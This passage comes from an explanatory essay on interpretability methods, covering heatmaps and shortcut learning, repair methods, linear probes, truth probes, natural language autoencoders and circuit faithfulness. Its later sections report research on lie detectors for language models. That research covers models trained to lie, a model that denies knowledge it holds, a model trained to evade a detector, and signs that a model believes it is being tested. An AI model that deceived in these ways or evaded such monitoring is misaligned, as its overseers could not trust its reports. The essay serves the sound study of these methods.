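| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The top row shows that networks with confounded training used the watermark as a shortcut, because their score dropped by 13 points once it stopped being a clue. The scores of networks with balanced training hardly varied. If heatmaps reveal what a network has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more after confounded training than after balanced training.

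Clark and colleagues measured this with five heatmap methods, including two variants of LRP. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image, ignoring plus and minus signs. For test images with a watermark, this ratio was about 2 whichever version of the collection the network was trained on, compared with about 1 for images without a watermark.

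They also calculated R², the share of the variation in this ratio explained by a given factor. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while the network's training, confounded or balanced, explained 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network, also gave the watermarked area more weight, and the watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation in its ratio. This agrees with the earlier scrambling tests, in which some heatmaps barely changed after researchers destroyed what the network had learned.

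Another experiment reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixel and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks trained on them did about as well as before, but one variant of LRP now gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark. This may be because the propagation rule calculates a pixel's contribution as its value times a weight, so a pixel with the value 0 receives no relevance, even if changing it would strongly affect the network's output. Reversing the code changed the bright watermark's values from high to low.

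In a second set of experiments, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Again, the importance most methods assigned depended on how bright the test picture was and very little on whether brightness had been a clue in training.

### What can be said in reply

These experiments do not overturn the finding about the horse classifier, because that finding also rested on interventions. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and adding the tag to a picture of a car made it classify the car as a horse. The 2019 study also compared two classifiers on the same kind of photograph, and only one of the heatmaps concentrated on the tag. If the heatmaps depended only on how prominent the tag was in the picture, both should have concentrated on it. But the comparison is imperfect because LRP uses different rules for Fisher vectors and neural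 networks.

Removing the plus and minus signs could also have hidden a difference between heatmaps. Suppose the watermark in one heatmap has scores of +3 and +3 for "dog", and in another has +3 and −3. The first watermark contributes 6 points to the answer and the second contributes nothing, but both have a total importance of 6 without the signs. LRP's sum rule holds only for the signed scores. Clark and colleagues measured how strongly an area stood out regardless of class, but someone asking why a network answered "dog" would want to know which areas favoured that answer.

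A faithful heatmap can highlight a watermark that gives no clue to the class, even when the network's mechanism is valid. The network may use the watermark's pixels to estimate what the fur underneath looks like. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" such a network would be unnecessary and might make it worse. A network trained on images without watermarks may also react to one, and the bottom row of the table suggests that these networks did, since their scores fell when watermarks appeared.

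Even with these replies, a bright watermark is not good evidence of a shortcut. The networks with balanced training gave nearly the same heatmaps as those with confounded training, so a user with only one network and its heatmaps could not have told which kind it was. What the network had learned did have a small, consistent effect on the heatmaps, and one variant of LRP separated the two kinds of training somewhat better than the other methods. Clark and colleagues accept that informativeness plays some part. They used one type of network and each method's default settings, so other combinations might do better.

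### Searching for a shortcut that nobody has named

The horse tag was unknown until Lapuschkin and colleagues found it, and people would most like heatmaps to help find such unknown shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using shortcuts they planted themselves. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures for one class.

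Before looking at any explanation, they checked by intervention whether each network had adopted the shortcut. Their *spurious score* for a signal c and a class j is

SC(c, j) = P(the model answers j once c is added | the model answered something else without c)

The score is the proportion of pictures from outside class j whose predicted class switches to j when someone adds the signal. If adding a hospital tag makes the network classify 90 out of 100 adult hands as children's hands, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network *spurious* if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and *normal* if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The Ferrari test was in effect this measurement on a single picture.

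With networks of both kinds available, they could compare heatmaps in three ways:

- The *known spurious signal detection* measure compares a spurious network's heatmap of a tagged picture with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern* measure compares the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks for a picture without the tag. A high value is bad, because a user who doesn't have a tagged picture would see nothing unusual.
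- The *false alarm* measure compares the heatmaps of normal and spurious networks for a tagged picture. A high value is bad, because a sound network looks as if it used the tag. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal one.

The table shows the results for plain gradients, one of four heatmap methods in the study, with the text tag as the signal. All values are visual similarities, where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

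| Measure | Bone age | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| False alarm against the ideal heatmap (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the normal networks' heatmaps matched the ideal picture of a shortcut more closely (0.76) than the spurious networks' did (0.71). The heatmaps therefore highlighted the tag but did not distinguish the networks that used it from those that ignored it. Clark and colleagues later found the same weakness with watermarks.

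The cause-for-concern values look better, since they imply that the two kinds of network produced different heatmaps for ordinary pictures, but that difference is of little use to someone without a sound network to compare theirs with. A heatmap also can't highlight a tag that is missing from the picture. All the heatmap methods had trouble with the blurred background, which is hard to see as a separate object, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

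Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw heatmaps, some saw the training pictures that most influenced the classifier's answer, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. A control group saw only the classifier's answers. In half of the conditions, the researchers told participants about possible shortcuts, and in the rest they left participants to find them. The median ratings of classifiers that used a shortcut were as follows.

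| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 4 |

The explanations lowered ratings from 4 to 3 even among people who had heard nothing about shortcuts. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and no uninformed group rejected the faulty classifiers. Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and had TCAV scores rejected them, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspected shortcut in advance.

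Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, provided that person uses images containing it. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious requires domain expertise. The spurious score can show that a hospital tag changes a network's estimate of bone age, but judging that the tag should not affect the estimate requires knowledge of bones and hospitals.

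### Repairing a model once the shortcut is known

To remove a shortcut from CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues deleted the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. After they deleted five parts, accuracy on trucks was 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with the logo added, so the logo had almost no effect. Deleting twenty parts lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of them also helped CLIP recognize trucks.

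*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five repair methods under harder conditions. In most of its datasets, a shortcut gave the right answer for nearly all the training pictures of at least one class. In one dataset, smiling faces usually had a bold watermark and other faces a faint one. Of the 800 training pictures, only eight showed a smiling face with a faint watermark, and only eight an unsmiling face with a bold one.

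Two of the methods do not use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer of the network on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. A group is a combination of class and shortcut, such as smiling with a faint watermark. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups on which it does worst.

The other three draw on interpretability research. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that component from every picture's activations, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes small changes to a picture until the network's prediction flips, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If the network now predicts "smiling" only because the watermark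 is bolder, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label, "not smiling".

The table gives each network's average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent. The researchers supplied correct group labels to the methods that need them. In the "even" versions both classes are strongly tied to the shortcut, and in the "uneven" version only one is.

| Task and shortcut | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
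|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, by watermark (even) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Cancer in tissue, by colour cast (even) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue, by colour cast (uneven) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, by size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Repair usually helped, and CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets in the full study, but its repaired smile detector was right only 51.2% of the time on its worst group. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. In these experiments, a second network trained on data without the shortcut stood in for a human expert as the teacher, so CFKD had access to something close to the right answers. However, it did not need the group labels that the other four methods required.

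Getting those labels was a serious obstacle, because in practice someone has to work out which training pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to do this with SpRAy. It worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. For the smile detector, however, only six of the 30 pictures that SpRAy put in one of the rare groups belonged there. For four of the nine datasets it gave no usable labels, even after people who knew what they were looking for had adjusted it extensively by hand. Some clusters reflected other features, such as a black bar across a few tissue images. These may have been unplanned shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to test this.

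It was also hard to tell whether a repair had succeeded. The researchers chose among settings using validation sets that, in most datasets, contained only two pictures from each rare group, so a network could get both right by luck. For the follicles, using SpRAy's labels to choose RR-ClArC settings was little better than choosing at random, and the chosen network did worse than the unrepaired one.

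CFKD's failure on the uneven tissue dataset remained unexplained. When Delzer and Bender looked at the altered images, they saw changed cells in some and mainly changed colour in others, as they would expect. They could not tell whether the images were realistic or whether the teacher had labelled them correctly, because that takes a pathologist's knowledge of how the tissue should look.

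## Probes: information that is present, used, or the right information to use

A probe works on the activations inside the network, whereas a heatmap scores parts of the input. Researchers can therefore use a probe to look for properties that are not found in any single pixel or word, such as whether a sentence is true.

At each layer, a language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, h. To build a probe for tense, researchers run many sentences through the model, record h for each one and label it "past" or "present". They then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from h, and leave the model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, a *linear probe* computes

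p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the others. w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and p depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

If someone had successfully probed the rejected pneumonia network for asthma, the result could have supported three claims of very different strength.

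| Claim | Evidence needed | In the pneumonia network |
|---|---|---|
| The property is readable | A probe predicts it in new cases, and not just by memorising | The probe picks out patients with asthma |
| The model uses it | Changing the property inside the model changes the output | Deleting the asthma direction changes the predicted risk |
| Using it is valid | A standard from outside the model | Doctors know that asthma makes it more dangerous to send a patient home |

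### What the probe has learned by itself

A probe is also a trained model, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training. If the activations preserve the identity of each word, a large probe can memorise which words are usually nouns, even if the model being probed does not represent nouns as a category.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured this effect in ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their probes sorted words into 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 and kept it fixed, so "cat" might have tag 7 wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

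A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

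Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they force a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, which may make the control task trivial and unlike real language. Researchers still use controls, but they now design them around whatever the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might have detected only how far along a chain of thought an activation came from, so the control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat their controls.

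### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe may find information that does not help the model with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses gave almost the same results. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. When the simplest network started with random numbers instead, its tense probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 60%.

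To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and watched what the model did. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the component of every activation that lies along the probe's direction. For a single direction w, this means replacing h with h − (w · h / w · w) w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until a probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.
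4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and compare its outputs with the originals.

The researchers studied BERT, a language model that predicts words. Its accuracy on this task was about 94% before they deleted any directions. They made the deletions just before BERT's final prediction step and, as a control, deleted the same number of random directions there.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
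|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT's predictions depended heavily on parts of speech. Probes could also easily detect the starts of phrases, but deleting that information did not harm the predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which deleting them from the final layer would not reveal. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting the starts and ends of phrases lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, so BERT used this information at least a little in that setting.

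Deletion can also remove too much. The procedure removed 738 directions to erase the grammatical relations between words, but even removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) examines more precise alternatives, including one that removes only the directions that separate the classes' average activations.

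The opposite intervention is *steering*, which adds a direction to the activations. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a direction trained to separate right answers from wrong ones had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. But in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, the probe's confidence in a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

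If steering along a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the property, because a different direction may be better for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) compared directions for detecting and steering truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour.

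None of these interventions tests whether the model should be using the information. Deleting part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions, and grammar explains why a word's part of speech should matter. Deleting the source tag from the horse classifier's activations might do as much damage, even though a source tag is not a good reason to classify an image as a horse.

### When the probe takes the shortcut

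People especially want a probe for truth because it might reveal when a model's output contradicts information inside the model. But even if the model represents truth, the probe may itself rely on a shortcut, reading something that only correlated with truth in the probe's training data.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed this with simple negations. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes did well on subjects missing from their training data, with up to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein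 and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

Another approach avoided labels altogether. *Contrast-consistent search* looks for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities. For each question, researchers give the model one text ending in "yes" and one ending in "no", and the probe turns the activations into two numbers, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

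(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, and the right term when one of them is close to 0. The hope was that few features other than the model's knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can fit the contrast-consistent search (CCS) objective perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question.

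The proof does not show which feature the method will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to questions about whether a film review was positive. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of its probes distinguished banana from shed perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Two other methods that don't use labels had similar errors, while an ordinary probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

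Farquhar and colleagues caution that the feature the "Alice" probes found might represent Alice's opinion, or might register only whether two words in the text matched.

### "True" or "commonly said"

An invented example shows how labels can settle such a question. Suppose a model's activations contain just two numbers for each statement: t is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while c is +1 if people commonly say it and −1 if they rarely do. The probe is

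p = σ(wₜt + w꜀c)

The training data contain "Paris is the capital of France", which is true and commonly said, and "Paris is the capital of Peru", which is neither. For both statements t = c, so the output depends only on the sum of the two weights. A probe with wₜ = 2 and w꜀ = 0, which tracks truth, therefore gives the same outputs as a probe with the weights swapped, which tracks commonness, however many statements of these two kinds are used. If training favours small weights, as it often does, it will set both weights to 1, and the probe will track a mixture of truth and commonness.

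Two more statements separate the candidates.

| Statement | t | c | Truth probe | Commonness probe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Paris is the capital of Peru | −1 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| People use only 10% of their brains | −1 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Lima lies east of Miami | +1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Labelling the brain statement "false" and the Lima statement "true" will make training favour the truth probe. But the labeller has to know that the claim about brains is a myth and that Lima is further east. Word counts can't supply that knowledge, because they only show which statements are common. Someone who believed the myth and thought Lima was further west would reverse both labels. Training would then favour the commonness probe, which would get a perfect score on a test set labelled by the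 same person.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created the same ambiguity in real models. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, such a probe scored 0.006 at identifying the true value in conversations with rivals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The model still represented the true value, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true values as labels, scored 1.000.

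Ordinary testing would not have revealed the ambiguity. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Jayabahu notes that the higher-scoring probe also had about twice as many training examples and may be reading a leftover copy of the value in the prompt. Its success also does not show that the model uses the information. Steering the lying Gemma model along the probe's direction made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful.

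### Lie detectors in 2026

Recent probes are applied to larger models and trained on more varied data, but coincidences in the training data still cause errors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false answer followed a character prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers then put both answers after the character prompt.

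They also built tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer the more probable continuation. In the compliance test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, but the true answer was written as "(13)" and only the false answer, "[11]", had the required format.

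The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.5 again means guessing. The bottom row gives results for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on data designed to separate truth from likelihood and compliance.

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
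| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Plain and negated statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, these older probes mostly ranked falsehoods that followed instructions above truths that did not. The new probe's perfect scores on the last two tests are expected from its training. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompt is more impressive, because its training data contained no such characters. Other coincidences probably remain, though. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the likelihood and compliance tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the character prompt.

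These scores also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that accurately tracked the flat-earther's beliefs would fail their test, though it might be useful to someone studying role-play.

Lies are even harder to detect with probes when models have learned to lie in training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models at the UK AI Security Institute. One model used feminine word forms for the user in French translations but denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers where the model's chain of thought showed signs of the hidden belief. The two probes they tested had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained models.

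Part of the drop reflects where the researchers set the threshold for calling something a lie. Both probes still scored 0.75 on how well they ranked lies above honest answers. A language model that read the chains of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected the lies by reading the same text. Cooney and colleagues also corrected an error in earlier code for one of the probes, which lowered that probe's reported detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

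Even a perfect truth probe would not catch all deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. Developers could also deliberately defeat a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the paper's own detector.

### Activations described in words

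A researcher who trains a probe has to choose in advance which property to look for. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, instead produce an English description of an activation. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so it favours texts from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

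Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the activation plays the role described. They imagine a description that contains a list of words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, deleting the claim, or replacing it with a false one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the reconstruction score.

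Anthropic's own experiments offer some support. Removing individual true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. But false claims on a related subject also mattered more than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right subject. Anthropic's researchers tested only claims about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it.

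Anthropic's researchers used steering as well as reconstruction. In one case, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about the activation's role, but point out that it comes from steering, not from the reconstruction score.

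Šekrst and Geld want explanations of an activation's role to be routinely tested by intervention. They would report these explanations separately from the parts of a description that identify the activation, and treat them as hypotheses until tested. They follow the example of an earlier study in which Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal "Texas" feature with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A wrong account of what the feature did would probably have predicted a different result. Šekrst and Geld would let people use untested descriptions to decide where to look next, but not as findings in a safety audit.

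The check is hardest to apply to hidden beliefs and goals, which are what auditors most want to find. Some descriptions suggested that Claude believed it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers made prompts more realistic and compared tests with ordinary use, the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation encoding only how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way. Artificial-looking requests from real users might show which of the two the activation encodes, but only if someone knew whether the model believed those requests were tests.

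## Circuits: a step-by-step account of a method that may be wrong

A probe or a text description deals with one activation at a time. A circuit connects many activations into a procedure, in which some parts of the network read the input, others combine the results, and others produce the answer. This much detail lets people ask whether the procedure would also work on untested inputs. But the account has to match the model first, and researchers usually check this with a single score.

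### Finding and scoring a circuit

Researchers represent a language model as a diagram of connected components. Most of these are *attention heads*, which move information from one word to another, or *MLP layers*, banks of neurons that process the information held at each word. A circuit is a small part of the diagram.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuit behind short calculations such as "226 − 68 =". Their procedure is typical:

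1. Run the model on a different calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "226 − 68 =", but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the answer shifts from 158 towards 38. Do this for every component, average over many calculations, and put the components with the largest effects into the circuit.
4. Replace every component outside the circuit with its average activation over all the arithmetic prompts, and measure how well the model still does.

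The usual score for the last step is

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. m(M) is its value for the full model, m(C) is its value with only the circuit C intact, and m(∅) is its value with nothing intact. With invented values of 10, 9 and 2, the score would be (9 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.875. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the score can be above 1 or below 0. It is above 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, and below 0 if the circuit does worse than the model with nothing intact.

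Circuit researchers call this score *faithfulness*, but it applies only to the inputs they choose. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for Llama3-8B averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations. They used only calculations that the model got right, so the score gives no information about how the model produces wrong answers.

Even small changes to the inputs can affect how well a circuit works. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four standard tasks. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions, which gave 136 pairs across three models. In only 43 pairs, both circuits worked about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of them did, and in seven neither did. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object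 in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A circuit with a high score can also combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Rai and colleagues then searched for a circuit on an even mixture of the two tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but 98% of its connections also belonged to at least one of the single-task circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two.

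The same could happen if a model solved some cases of a task by a sound method and others by a shortcut, as the horse classifier did. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the inputs by which connections matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group, much like clustering heatmaps with SpRAy.

### Matching the outputs or matching the steps

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the real ones for inputs from a stated range.

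The model that works out 3! by adding 1 + 2 + 3 shows the difference. An explanation of its answer as 1 × 2 × 3 would get the output right, since both make 6. But the model's running totals are 1, 3 and 6, while multiplication would give 1, 2 and 6, so checking the middle step would show that the explanation is wrong. Neither kind of faithfulness requires the model's method to be sound, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a model's true mechanism may sometimes be a collection of faulty heuristics.

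The faithfulness score mainly tests behaviour. It is more demanding than a comparison of outputs alone, because the circuit consists of the model's own parts, but very different circuits can still score equally well. Chen, Jin and colleagues demonstrated this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The task was to finish sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". They found one circuit, then searched for another while penalising the reuse of connections from the first.

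Both subcircuits got every sentence right with all other connections set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of more than 30,000 in the model. They shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either.

Researchers also check whether a circuit is complete by deleting it and running the rest of the model. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first subcircuit, accuracy fell to 46%, which is no better than guessing between the two names. This does not show that the first subcircuit was the only one that could do the task, because over 92% of the second was still in place, even though such a fall would normally suggest that the deleted subcircuit contained everything important. In a further search, they found a subcircuit with just three connections, and they could still find another good one after ruling out any one of the three.

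Part of the reason is that the number of possible subcircuits grows very quickly with the size of a network, while the test only requires the right outputs on a limited set of inputs. Networks also store information redundantly, so different routes can carry it to the output. And different procedures can compute the same thing. For example, the logical operation XOR gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs.

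Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which was small enough for them to check every subcircuit. They found 85 subcircuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each had an average of 535.8 interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They also started from two candidate procedures and intervened on the neurons that might carry out each step. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons. Checking intermediate steps is therefore not enough by itself to single out one explanation.

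These networks are tiny. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several operations at once, so a large model that performs many tasks might allow fewer alternative explanations. But the number rose steeply with network size, and the GPT-2 result suggests that the problem persists in language models.

Whether it matters that two explanations score equally well depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that allows this. It matters more to someone judging validity, because only one of the two may describe a sound method. For 3!, adding 1, 2 and 3 gives the same answer as multiplying them, but only multiplication is a sound method for factorials. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single ideal explanation. They may be right,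 but current tests cannot always identify it.

### Addition on a clock face

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, gives one of the most complete accounts of a circuit. They trained a small network with one layer of attention heads to do addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, where counting starts again from 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 makes 150, which becomes 37.

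There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It quickly memorised the training pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network and found that it turns addition into rotation:

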